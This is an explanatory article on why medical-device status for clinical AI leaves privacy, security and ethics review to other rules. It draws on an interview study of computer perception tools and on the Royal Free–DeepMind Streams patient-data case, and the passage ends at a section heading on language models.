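# Privacy, security and ethics review of clinical AI: why medical-device status does not supply the procedures, and what has been proposed

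## What medical-device status covers and what it leaves to other rules

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help clinicians diagnose, monitor or treat patients, or to do some of the related paperwork. Hospitals use it to read scans, warn of sepsis and draft notes. Much of it is legally a medical device, as are pacemakers and thermometers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025 (*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, JAMA, 2025).

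A device regulator assesses whether a product is safe and performs well enough for the purpose its maker has stated. Before using the product, a hospital also needs to know whether it may use patients' data this way, whether an attacker could get in through the software, and whether the project needs approval from an ethics committee. Separate laws govern these matters and often put the duty on the hospital, whereas device law puts it on the maker.

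### How software becomes a medical device

The usual definition comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) counts software as a medical device in its own right if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and achieves it without being part of a hardware device. A phone app that assesses moles for skin cancer meets this definition, but code that drives an insulin pump does not. Countries have since interpreted the term differently, and IMDRF (2025) now uses the broader phrase "medical device software" to cover both standalone software and software that is part of a hardware device.

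Suppose a company sells hospitals an app for patients who are recovering from severe depression. The app runs in the background on the patient's phone, records movement, sleep and typing, and calculates a daily risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, the hospital's community mental health team gets an alert that the patient may be heading for a relapse.

This app is almost certainly a medical device in Britain. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), sets a two-part test in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last revised in July 2026. The product must have a medical purpose, and it must do more than store data, pass it on unchanged, show fixed content or do a calculation the user can easily check. Predicting relapse counts as a medical purpose, and processing data with AI meets the second condition. One of the MHRA's examples is software that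 monitors phone use and raises an alarm when the data suggest a coming relapse.

That test depends mostly on the maker's intended purpose, which is the use the maker states in its labelling, instructions and advertising. Regulators read those materials as an outside observer would. A maker that writes "for wellbeing only" on its website but promises a lower risk of depression in its social media posts has a medical purpose. Clinicians can also help bring a product under device law, even if its code doesn't change. If health professionals regularly recommend a wellbeing app to patients with moderate depression, MHRA expects the maker either to treat the app as a device or to make sure the recommendations stop.

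MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) splits a good statement of purpose into four elements:

- what the software does and where it fits in a patient's care
- which patients it is for
- who operates it, and with what training
- the physical and computing environment it runs in

If the maker of the relapse app doesn't say which patients the app is for, the agency assumes the largest possible group, and the maker then needs evidence for all of them. The guidance gives the example of an eye-disease tool for "patients with diabetes" whose training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The agency's corrected description specifies that age group and type of diabetes, the trained optometrists who may use the tool, and the scanners it works with.

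### Risk classes and who checks the evidence

Once software is a medical device, its risk class decides how much outside checking it gets. Britain and the EU have four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. In Class I, the lowest, the maker self-certifies by declaring that the product meets the rules and registering it. From Class IIa upwards, an independent, government-appointed organisation must assess the product before sale. Britain calls this organisation an approved body and the EU calls it a notified body.

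The United States divides medical devices into three classes, and the FDA does the reviewing itself. McNair and Price (2019), in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, describe general controls for Class I, additional special controls for Class II, and premarket approval for Class III, which includes devices that sustain life. Most Class I devices reach the US market without premarket review.

The relapse app could be classed differently in Great Britain and Ireland. Under British rules, its class would probably depend on how much clinicians rely on the score. If they treat it as decisive when choosing a patient's care, the MHRA would probably put the app in Class IIa. A manufacturer that thinks clinicians treat the score as one prompt among several can try for Class I, but it needs evidence of this before sale and has to keep monitoring how people use the product afterwards. The MHRA suggests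 building a check on this into the software, for instance by asking clinicians to record what else they took into account.

EU law allows less self-certification. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa at least, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. MHRA concludes that almost all mental health software that is a device will be Class IIa or above in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, and many app stores do not separate it from the rest of the UK, so a maker who sells through them has to satisfy both regimes. In practice, fewer makers can therefore self-certify than the British rules alone would allow, though those who supply hospitals in Great Britain directly can still do so.

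MHRA illustrates what an outside reviewer looks for with a hypothetical product that helps family doctors spot gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. The maker had tested it on images from a single specialist centre, which used one type of scanner and specialist radiographers. More than 80% of the patients were women, and no family doctor had tried the software. The maker had to run a new study with family doctors and narrow the age range, which delayed the product by two years.

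This scrutiny is serious, but it only concerns whether the evidence supports the stated use. It does not cover whether a given clinic may lawfully send its scans to the maker's servers, or whether the clinic's network is safe to connect.

### The laws that govern privacy, security and ethics

The main US health-privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). McNair and Price explain that the Department of Health and Human Services enforces HIPAA's privacy and security rules, while a separate set of federal rules, the Common Rule, governs research on people. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data and gives health data extra protection. The UK has its own version of the GDPR. Cybersecurity rules are the most scattered, spread across device law, privacy law, and laws that protect essential services such as hospitals.

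| Body of rules | What sets it off | Who must act | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device law | The maker states a medical purpose | The maker | Before sale, then for as long as the product is on the market |
| HIPAA (US) | A health-care provider, an insurer or one of their contractors handles identifiable health information | That provider, insurer or contractor | From the first handling of the data; again after a breach |
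| GDPR (EU and UK) | An organisation handles personal data; a high-risk use calls for a data protection impact assessment | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | Before the use starts; again when the risk changes |
| Cybersecurity rules | A maker sells connected software, or a hospital runs systems that hold patient data | The maker for its product, the hospital for its network | Before sale for the maker; continuously for the hospital |
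| Research ethics rules | A project counts as research on people | The researchers and their institution | Before the research starts |

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks of a planned use of personal data and how the organisation will reduce them. In research ethics review, an independent committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, examines a study before it begins.

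Whether privacy and research rules apply has little to do with what the software does. If a US hospital gives the relapse app to its patients, HIPAA applies to the data. If a patient downloads the same app independently, HIPAA will usually not apply, and the patient depends mostly on the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces a separate breach-notification rule for personal health records. The Common Rule covers research that has federal funding and, in many instances, research at institutions that receive any federal research money. It does not cover quality improvement, which is work a hospital does purely to improve its own care, even if the patients, phones and alerts are the same as in a research study.

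Device law overlaps with these other rules. Makers must address the security of their own products, and they generally need ethics review before testing a device on patients in a clinical trial. But the hospital remains responsible for its network, its patient records and any pilot it runs for its own purposes.

### Three ways regulation can be nominal

A tool is regulated in name only when it has, or should have, medical-device status but little outside checking or practical instruction follows. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

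Self-certification is the most familiar case. If the relapse app's maker puts it in Class I in Britain, the maker judges its own evidence, uploads its own declaration and pays a fee of £300 a year for each category of device. The regulator, the MHRA, can ask for the technical file and sometimes does, but its *Register medical devices to place on the market* warns that registration is not "any form of accreditation, certification, approval or endorsement". Products that a hospital makes and uses only on its own site get even less attention, because the MHRA encourages registration for them but does not require it.

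A regulator can also choose not to enforce the rules for a tool that is legally a device. The FDA calls this enforcement discretion. In *Step 7*, a page of its online guide for software makers, the agency says it "does not intend to enforce requirements" for certain lower-risk functions at present. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of slides from the agency's digital health centre, compares three mental health apps. An app with daily motivational tips is not a device. The FDA intends to use enforcement discretion for an app that gives people with diagnosed anxiety a coping "Skill of the Day". An app that delivers behavioural therapy alongside a clinician's care gets full oversight.

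The FDA would probably supervise the relapse app, because it analyses an individual patient's data and produces a specific output for clinicians, although FDA guidance from 2026 is relevant to exactly which software is supervised. *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), an explainer from the US National Institutes of Health, recommends that makers still follow testing standards and keep a quality management system when the FDA does not enforce its requirements. Because this is only advice, a hospital cannot assume that a maker followed it.

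Enforcement discretion can also cover ethics review. In January 2026 the FDA began taking applications for a pilot that links unauthorized digital devices to a new Medicare payment scheme for chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a maker may ask the agency not to enforce the premarket authorization requirement or its own rules on informed consent and institutional review boards. The agency plans to admit about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, excludes devices with a potential for serious risk, and expects participants to seek authorization eventually.

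Clinics that use a pilot device must obtain "enhanced consent", according to *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. This consent tells patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data. Telling patients is useful, but it does not replace a committee that can refuse to let a study begin.

The remaining way is harder to see because the product really is regulated. A reviewer has examined it and the certificate is genuine, but the hospital takes the certificate as proof of things nobody examined. Official wording can encourage this mistake. MHRA disclaims any endorsement on one page, but in guidance on an advice service for developers and health-care staff it states that registering "proves that medical devices comply with relevant regulation". The agency last reviewed that guidance in August 2022, and it was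 still online in July 2026. A hospital buyer who read only that guidance would have official grounds for making no further checks. Because fraudulent registration certificates with its logo are in circulation, FDA in the United States has had to explain that it issues none and that a listing in its database does not mean approval.

More outside review would fix the problem with self-certification, and enforcement would fix the problem with discretion. Neither would do much to help a hospital that assumes a certificate covers more than it does. Even the strictest device review does not cover the hospital's own data, network and research plans, so Class III status protects a hospital no better than Class I in those areas.

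### Who has to do what for the relapse app

IMDRF gives the manufacturer ultimate legal responsibility for meeting device rules wherever it sells the product. The manufacturer writes the intended purpose, gathers the evidence, determines the device class, registers the app and secures its own code. After launch, it reports adverse events and monitors how people use the product. If it adds a feature that listens to the patient's voice, it has to check that the change still fits the stated purpose and supply evidence for the addition. MHRA calls the gradual failure to do this "function creep".

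The hospital has different duties from the maker. In Europe and the UK, the hospital normally decides why and how its patients' data are used, so it has to assess the privacy risks before the first patient installs the app. In the United States, it needs a contract that binds the maker to HIPAA's terms, and it has to include the app in its security risk analysis. If it wants to study the app, it has to find out whether the study needs ethics review. It also has to keep to the app's stated purpose. A hospital that adapts the app for teenagers with bipolar disorder and offers it under its own name may become the manufacturer of the modified device under the IMDRF definition, and take on all the maker's duties.

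Some necessary jobs are on neither list, or lie across both:

- **Checking the score on local patients.** The maker's evidence may come from another country, another age group or another brand of phone. Altuna (2026), in *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, a review of digital tests for dementia, warns that an apparent change in a patient can be an artefact of the hardware or software, and the same could easily happen here when a patient buys a new phone. The FDA's draft guidance, as Guerrieri summarizes it, recommends that makers plan to monitor performance after launch. The JAMA article, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, goes further and argues for repeated monitoring at local level. Neither gives the job to a named person at the hospital.
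- **Testing the connection.** The maker secures the app and the hospital secures its network. The link that carries alerts from the maker's servers into the hospital's records belongs to both of them, and each can reasonably suppose that the other has tested it.
- **Deciding whether a pilot is research.** Suppose the hospital gives the app to half its clinics and compares admissions. That could be quality improvement or it could be research, and often the people who want to run the project make the first judgement themselves.
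- **Acting on updates.** When the maker adds voice recording, the hospital's privacy assessment is out of date. The hospital has the duty to revise it, but the event that makes the revision necessary happens at the maker, perhaps in a routine overnight update.

A good contract can allocate all four jobs, and a well-run hospital will have one. England also goes some way towards naming people for them through the clinical safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by a hazard log, that a health IT system is safe enough for a given use. But a hospital that has only the device certificate will not learn from it that these jobs exist.

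### Five questions

What such a hospital lacks is a step-by-step procedure, and an instruction has to answer five questions to deserve the name:

1. What is the step?
2. Who carries it out?
3. What evidence does it need?
4. Who can stop the tool?
5. What triggers a repeat?

Anyone can apply these questions to a law, a hospital policy or a certification scheme and see which answers are missing. For the relapse app, the GDPR's impact assessment does fairly well. The organisation in charge of the data must describe in writing the planned use, the risks to patients and the measures against them. It must review the assessment if the risk changes, and the data protection authority can order the use to stop. The regulation gives much less guidance on how to judge a model that infers someone's mood from their typing, so even here a hospital has to supply much of the method.

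The FDA has publicly backed checking the alert threshold on the hospital's own patients. But US device law does not specify who should run the check, how many patients it needs, how many missed relapses are too many, who may then switch the alerts off, or whether the check must be repeated after an update.

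## An interview study in which clinicians and scholars describe the missing procedures

The relapse app is an example of what some researchers call computer perception, which is software that infers a person's mental state or behaviour from phones, wearables, voice recordings or video. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 102 people about bringing such software into patient care. Some of the scholars and clinicians described tools that have medical-device status, but said the people who build and use them are unsure how to carry out privacy, security and ethics reviews.

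### How the team ran the interviews

The researchers, mostly from Baylor College of Medicine in Houston and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, held the interviews by video between January and August 2023. They spoke to 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17, 20 caregivers (all parents), 20 clinicians, 21 developers, and 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy or philosophy. The article calls the adolescents patients, although nine of them had no clinical diagnosis. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes, and every participant watched a 90-second video explaining computer perception.

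Two researchers coded each transcript, labelling each passage by topic, and the team then grouped the labels into seven themes. Another team member checked every summary. These steps make it less likely that one reader's interpretation shaped the results, but they don't show whether an interviewee was right about how hospitals work.

The interviewers asked all five groups about the same topics, including accuracy, bias, unintended uses, and data security and privacy. The published list of topics does not include regulation, but participants could raise other concerns.

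### A regulated tool without instructions

Clinicians and scholars said that existing rules, such as those for medical devices, can and should cover many computer perception tools, but that few concrete guidelines exist for putting those rules into practice. Ethics and policy experts added that organisations may feel more comfortable adopting a tool once it nominally counts as a regulated device. Without step-by-step guidance, developers and clinicians then often have to guess how to handle data privacy, security and ethics review.

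The experts may be right that device status can itself discourage further checks, but the evidence is thin. Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2025) include sample quotations in their preprint, which has almost the same title. One clinician asked for "governance pathways" with clear boundaries and said nobody can expect clinicians to start using these tools "out of the blue". One scholar described companies that don't know the existing rules or try to get around them, and clinician-researchers who go ahead without considering how privacy law applies. None of the printed quotations on governance describes a hospital that relaxed its checks because a tool had device status, and none mentions security testing. The full transcripts may contain better support, but the team keeps them private to protect participants.

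Interviewees also described a grey zone that clinical tools share with consumer wellness products. An app sold for wellbeing may track the same data as a medical one, monitor people just as continuously and suggest what might be wrong with them, yet escape device rules because of how its maker describes it. Scholars worried that patients would end up relying on algorithms nobody had vetted. (The FDA revised its policy on wellness products in January 2026, so these interviews describe an earlier boundary.)

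Experts in the interviews also reported that small teams sometimes struggle with the time and cost of formal ethics and security reviews. One scholar recalled developers who were willing to take ethics into account until they saw a framework that was "super specific and really demanding". This makes the missing procedures harder to write, because they have to be specific to be useful. The detail that would help an uncertain clinician could put off a five-person company unless someone else, most obviously a hospital with enough staff, does part of the work.

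Interviewees said that proprietary algorithms often reach the market faster than open-source ones but are opaque. They said outsiders can audit open-source algorithms, though these need more technical support. A hospital that buys a closed-source product therefore depends on its maker for much of the information it would need for a security review.

A companion article, *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), identifies four design priorities from the project's interviews with developers: explaining outputs in context, fitting existing clinical workflows, customising without overdoing it, and innovating in ways clinicians will accept. To fit a tool into the workflow, one developer said, the team first interviews clinicians for an hour or two about the problem, who will use the tool and how they will get access to it, and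 only then decides where the tool should go. None of the four priorities is a procedure for privacy, security or ethics review, even though the interviewers asked about data security and privacy. I wouldn't infer neglect from the omission, because the analysis focused on design features.

### Reading the counts

The study's figures for governance and privacy are far apart:

| Theme | Scholars (21) | Developers (21) | Clinicians (20) | Caregivers (20) | Adolescents (20) | Total (102) |
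| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation and governance | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Data privacy and protection | 19 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 16 | 88 |

A person counts once under a theme if the researchers assigned at least one of that person's remarks to it. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues present the figures as descriptive only, with good reason. The interviewers asked everyone about privacy, so a high count was likely, but people who talked about regulation may well have brought it up themselves. The 85 who did not mention regulation may have had no view on it, or no occasion to give one.

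The figure of 17 also covers more than missing procedures, because it includes anyone who talked about wellness apps, legal liability, proprietary code or the need to involve patients. The authors don't report how many people said that step-by-step instructions were lacking. Clinicians and scholars pressed this point most, and no more than 12 of them made it.

The authors report a strong consensus among respondents from all groups that patients and other users should help design the governance of these tools, but their table doesn't match this. It lists one caregiver and no adolescents under regulation and governance, where they place this finding, so any consensus was almost entirely among professionals.

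Families may have said little about governance because they assumed somebody had already taken care of it. Deeney, Sonig and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*, analysed interviews with the project's 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers. Of the 40 participants, 28 had moderate to high trust in existing data protections, and none had low trust. Many assumed HIPAA covered the data. One caregiver wanted to know that the technology was "HIPAA approved", though HIPAA has no approval process for products. HIPAA does not cover many of the companies that make these tools, and it does not protect data once someone has removed the identifying details, which is hard to do properly with a voice or a face.

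These families treated a law's name as proof that a check had been done, much as the experts said organisations do with device status. Deeney and colleagues acknowledge that the families may trust clinicians and institutions more than other users would, because they had already joined a research study.

### The personalized roadmap

The remedy that Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose is a "personalized roadmap", a plan that the patient, any caregivers and the clinician-researchers draw up together when the patient consents to monitoring. It settles four matters:

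- which signals the software will monitor and share
- when and how people will see the results
- which combinations of signals should lead to a call, a referral or a change of treatment
- what to do when the software's conclusion conflicts with the patient's account or the clinician's judgement

For the relapse app, a patient might agree to share sleep and movement data but not typing. The mental health team might promise to phone if the risk score stays high for two days. If the patient then says nothing is wrong, the plan might be for the patient and team to first discuss whether a new phone or a week of night shifts could explain the score.

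Kostick-Quenet and two colleagues first suggested roadmaps in response to a narrower problem. An expert working group had concluded, in *Returning Individual Research Results from Digital Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (2023), that existing ethical frameworks could not guide researchers on whether, when and how to tell participants what data from their phones and wearables showed. This origin helps explain why the plan is detailed about feedback to patients but offers little on institutional review.

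Of the five questions, the roadmap best answers what the step is, at least for monitoring and feedback. Its answer on who carries out the step is less complete, because it specifies who writes the plan but leaves each team to decide who watches for alerts. That matters because one scholar in the interviews warned of a "false safety net", in which a patient believes a doctor is following the data when nobody is.

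The authors set no standard of evidence that a tool must meet before a patient's plan can include it. They write that evidence-based guidelines for integrating these tools don't yet exist, and call for trials of different arrangements in different settings.

The authors want patients to control which data they share, so a patient can stop some or all of their own monitoring. But if the relapse app starts missing relapses across the hospital, no roadmap gives anyone the authority to switch it off for all patients.

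The authors call the roadmap a living document but name no event that would require a review. One developer interviewed explained why software needs such a trigger. A doctor makes a decision using one version, an update arrives in the background, and the new version would have advised something else, leaving the doctor to ask, "Now what do I do in this case?" For *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications*, Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho (2021) had already asked a panel of experts to rate proposed safeguards. The panel agreed strongly that reviewing tools after launch and after updates was necessary, but only moderately that it was feasible.

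### Dynamic consent

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues want roadmaps to include dynamic consent. Patients usually sign one broad form at the start, often without understanding what the software will collect or who may use the data later. With dynamic consent, they keep receiving explanations and can allow or refuse particular uses at any stage. The patient using the relapse app could agree to clinical monitoring in March, refuse a drug company's request in June and turn off location tracking in September.

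This would improve on a single signature, and the privacy step would be repeated under the patient's control, but it is uncommon. Deeney and colleagues found that most clinical research still uses traditional consent, with exceptions in areas such as genomics and long-term biobanks. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, an article on European law, reports that existing platforms show the approach is technically feasible and makes data use more transparent, but that their effect on people's engagement and decisions is mixed.

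Patients may not want all the information either. Four of the 40 people in the study by Deeney and colleagues said seeing how others used their data would only frustrate them if they could do nothing about it. They often couldn't do much, because hospitals and researchers themselves have trouble tracing data after it is shared again.

### Security testing and committee review

Neither the roadmap nor dynamic consent includes a security test. A patient can decide whether to share sleep data but cannot judge whether an attacker could reach it on the maker's servers. A weakness there would expose every patient at once, so someone has to test the system before the first roadmap is written. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues list privacy safeguards and governance structures as subjects for further study, but they do not say who should run a security test or what result would be good enough.

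The authors also leave out ethics committees. They have clinician-researchers write the plan when patients consent, which fits best in a study that a committee has already approved. They expect roadmaps to be used in routine care too, but don't explain how a clinic should decide whether its use of a tool needs a committee's approval. A patient's agreement can't settle that, because part of a committee's job is to judge whether researchers should be asking patients to agree.

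Researchers in this field have some procedural help. *An Ethics Checklist for Digital Health Research in Psychiatry* (Shen, Silverman and colleagues, 2022) is meant to promote careful design of studies that use such data. But the interviewees were worried about the move from research into everyday care, when a hospital buys a finished product.

The authors may have left these gaps because they consider other dangers worse. They describe false alarms, opaque measurements and data privacy as "largely tractable" problems that already get plenty of attention. They worry more that clinicians will come to trust sensor data over what patients tell them, and a roadmap is a sensible response to that worry.

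### From perceptions to an audit

The study covers one field, and its recruitment limits what participants could know about ordinary hospitals. The team recruited adolescents and caregivers from a related study validating computer perception tools, and found clinicians and developers through published literature and professional networks. Of the 20 clinicians, 14 were also researchers and three were also developers, leaving three who only treated patients. The five groups did not include hospital privacy officers, security staff or ethics committee members, who would know best whether procedures exist.

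The interviewees may therefore have complained that guidelines are missing because nobody has written them, because existing guidelines never reached them, or because the guidelines that did reach them were too vague to use. A hospital would need new procedures in the first case, better communication in the second, and clearer drafting in the third.

The interviews are also old for this field. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues submitted the article in June 2025 and the journal accepted it that November, more than two years after the last interview. Participants could not have commented on the rules and guidance that regulators issued in 2025 and 2026, some of which may have filled gaps described in the interviews.

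Measuring the gap would require an audit. Researchers could ask a sample of hospitals that use these tools for their privacy assessments, latest security tests and decisions on ethics review, and for the name of whoever signed each document. They could compare the documents' dates with the software's update history to see whether anyone had repeated the checks after the product changed.

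## Patient data and the Streams app at the Royal Free Hospital

Published letters and a court judgment make it possible to compare dates in this way for one hospital group, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. In autumn 2015 the trust gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind needed them for Streams, a phone app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient might have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

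Streams ran a fixed formula that NHS England had introduced across the health service in 2014, and did not use machine learning. The formula compares a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, with a baseline from earlier tests. If the result suggested kidney injury, the app sent an alert and the patient's medical history to a clinician's phone. The privacy failures therefore did not come from machine learning, and a hospital could repeat them with any software that needs patient records.

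### Steps that came late

*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) traces the project to July 2015, when clinicians at the trust approached DeepMind. The patient records covered five years of admissions, discharges and test results, including blood tests that family doctors had sent to the trust's laboratories. The trust did not tell the patients or ask for their consent.

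The dates in the table come from Powles and Hodson, the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024) and the Royal Free's *Request for information* (2016). The last is a letter to the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on patient confidentiality.

| Step | Date | What was late or missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-sharing agreement | 29 September 2015 | It allowed uses well beyond kidney injury |
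| Privacy impact assessment | Begun 8 October 2015 | The trust had already signed the agreement |
| Transfer of records | October or November 2015 | Patients had no notice and no chance to object |
| Tests with patient data | 14–16 December 2015, 6–12 February 2016, 9–11 May 2016 | Implied consent did not cover testing, and the app was not yet a registered device |
| Device registration | 30 August 2016 | All three tests were over |
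| Clinical use | Early 2017 | The data protection regulator was still investigating |

The Court of Appeal dates the transfer to October, but Powles and Hodson say it began on 18 November.

The timing of the privacy assessment mattered because the agreement had already fixed what DeepMind could do with the data. The agreement allowed DeepMind to build tools "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and did not rule out AI. According to Powles and Hodson, the assessment also left out the historical records and the patients who would never have the relevant blood test. At the time, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, only recommended such assessments. The GDPR has since made them compulsory for high-risk uses.

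The only outside check before the transfer was an NHS self-assessment form on data security. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, reviewed DeepMind's answers in December 2015, after the data had moved, and judged the data centre secure. It was not responsible for assessing whether the trust should have sent the records there.

In November 2015, a research ethics committee approved a DeepMind project to predict kidney injury with machine learning. The project was separate from Streams, and DeepMind never pursued it. The trust classed Streams as patient care, so it did not put the app through research review.

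### The Commissioner's decision

The ICO ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. Its press release, carried in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017), criticised the trust for not adequately informing patients that the test would use their data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free*, a law firm's summary, the ICO also found that:

- the trust had not shown that testing the app's safety required 1.6 million records
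- patients who did not know about the testing could not object to it
- the written agreement with DeepMind was deficient
- nobody had assessed the privacy risks before the project started

The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any later trials, explain how future trials would respect patient confidentiality, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit. It did not fine the trust or order it to stop. Streams was by then in daily use on the wards, and it remained in use.

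Nine months earlier, in October 2016, the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, had suggested a firmer response. She proposed that the trust suspend the monthly updates until it had resolved the problems, and that it consider taking the data back. But her office had no statutory powers at the time, and the data feed continued.

### Why "direct care" did not cover testing

NHS staff can share a patient's information for that patient's own treatment without asking each time. The law treats consent as implied, because someone who goes to hospital with chest pain expects the doctor to show the notes to a cardiologist. The trust relied on this rule for Streams. *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel* (Caldicott, 2016), written after a meeting that May, recorded the trust's position that patients had consented implicitly because the project was entirely direct care.

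The trust's own account of the tests undermined this. In its July letter, the Royal Free wrote that nobody would rely on Streams for patient care until the safety checks were complete, so the trust must have sent the records mainly to test software. In a December letter, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), the National Data Guardian, Caldicott, concluded that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. She also thought patients could not reasonably have expected the transfer.

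The trust's medical director, Powis (2016), objected to the word "developing", replying that DeepMind had used patient data only to test the app in a live setting, as clinical safety rules required. Evidence in the later court case supports him on this point, since DeepMind had designed the app with made-up data. Google also told the court that testing involved the records of only 200 to 300 patients. The claimant's lawyers disputed that figure, and the judges did not settle it. If it is right, it is even harder to explain why DeepMind needed 1.6 million records at that stage.

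Caldicott did not change her mind. The National Data Guardian (2018) later restated the argument that safety testing on 1.6 million identifiable records was not direct care either, because any help the app gave patients during the tests was secondary to the purpose of the transfer. She wanted hospitals to consider testing separately from the use of a finished system.

Powles and Hodson objected more broadly to the range of patients whose records DeepMind held. The trust said kidney injury affects more than one in six inpatients, so most people in the dataset would probably never need the app, and some had already died. If the possibility of future kidney injury were enough to justify holding someone's records, they argued, DeepMind could hold the records of every NHS patient.

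Under NHS safety rules, the trust was expected to test a new system on live data before authorising its use, but implied consent did not cover such a test. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows hospitals to share confidential information without consent in specific circumstances. The trust did not apply to use it, and Powles and Hodson doubted that the transfer fitted those circumstances neatly. A much smaller test, with the consent of a few hundred patients, might have satisfied the rules on both safety and consent. Caldicott accepted that hospitals needed more guidance on using identifiable data to develop and test new technology. The clinicians in the interview study similarly complained that rules came without instructions.

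### What the device regulator was asked

Nobody consulted the MHRA before the transfer or the first test. Business Insider's *The NHS plans to carry on trialling Google's kidney monitoring app* quotes a spokesman as saying the agency had been in contact with Google since 4 May 2016 about whether the app needed registering. That was five days after *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the data transfer and five days before the third test. Later that month the trust told Caldicott that it would register the app when it was ready for widespread use.

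On 1 June the campaign group medConfidential (2016) asked the MHRA whether the device running Streams was subject to the agency's rules, and whether the app's version of the kidney formula could be audited to the standard required for an exemption. Both questions concerned device law. DeepMind stopped using the app in July and completed the registration on 30 August.

It is less clear whether DeepMind should have registered Streams before testing it. Powles and Hodson say it should have. In *Freedom of Information request about the Streams app* (2021), the MHRA treated Streams as a Class I device. The agency explained that it would not have been notified of a clinical investigation, because makers do not need one before putting a CE mark on such a device to declare that it meets European rules. This explains why the agency had no study to review, but it does not settle whether a hospital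 could test a prototype without a CE mark on its wards.

Registering Streams as a medical device did not address the transfer of patient data to DeepMind. DeepMind certified the app itself, as a Class I product, and none of the published correspondence shows the MHRA examining the legal basis for the transfer. In October 2016 Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, sent the agency her concerns about consent, patient information, the contract and the privacy assessment. In that letter, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), she acknowledged that most of these concerns were probably outside the agency's remit. She also wrote that DeepMind was still seeking to comply with device law, apparently unaware that the company had registered the app six weeks earlier.

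The trust and DeepMind announced a new five-year partnership that November. Their press release, quoted in IAPP's *NHS DeepMind Health to work together again on Streams app*, cited prototype testing and MHRA registration and described Streams as "ready to be deployed". Seven months later, the ICO ruled that the trust had broken the law in that testing.

### The defence, the audit and the court claim

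The trust's best argument for sending so many records was that any former patient might arrive at the emergency department, where missing history could lead to avoidable harm. The kidney formula needs only a year of creatinine results, but a doctor treating the patient also wants to know about earlier kidney injuries or a transplant. The argument is a serious reason to give a full set of records to a working app, but not to a prototype that nobody could rely on.

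The trust also said that DeepMind was only a data processor, a contractor that handles data on the hospital's instructions, and that it did not use the records for machine learning. But the original contract gave Google and DeepMind wider rights. The two sides replaced it in November 2016. The Royal Free's *Request for Information* (2016), a second letter to Caldicott, lists a new privacy assessment, and leaflets and posters for patients. After the ICO's ruling, DeepMind publicly accepted that it had made mistakes.

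The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and reported in 2018. According to Royal Free London, it concluded that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful, that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, and that there was no reason to doubt the data's security. The auditors also decided that the earlier testing had been part of direct care, because its only purpose was the eventual use of Streams in treating patients. This conclusion contradicted both the ICO and Caldicott.

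To judge whether the trust had breached its duty of confidence, the auditors asked whether the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The National Data Guardian replied that the test should be what a patient would reasonably expect. She pointed out that the auditors relied heavily on a case that concerned anonymised data and was decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. She had no authority to rule on the law, but the trust had relied on implied consent, which is supposed to come from the patient. In July 2019 the ICO said it had no outstanding concerns about the current processing of data in Streams, but this did not change its finding about the testing. The trust stopped using the app to detect kidney injury about four months later.

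Andrew Prismall, a patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records they had received. He claimed damages for loss of control over private information. English procedure required all 1.6 million people to have the same interest in the claim, so even the person with the weakest case needed a realistic chance of winning. The judges imagined someone who visited the hospital once with a minor injury and then described the visit on social media. That person might have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the record, so the High Court struck out the claim in 2023. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024.

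The appeal judges stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. They also declined to define the limits of direct care. The High Court judge had found that "some, but by no means all" of the disputed uses were direct care, which gives little guidance to a hospital planning a similar test.

### What language models add to a privacy review

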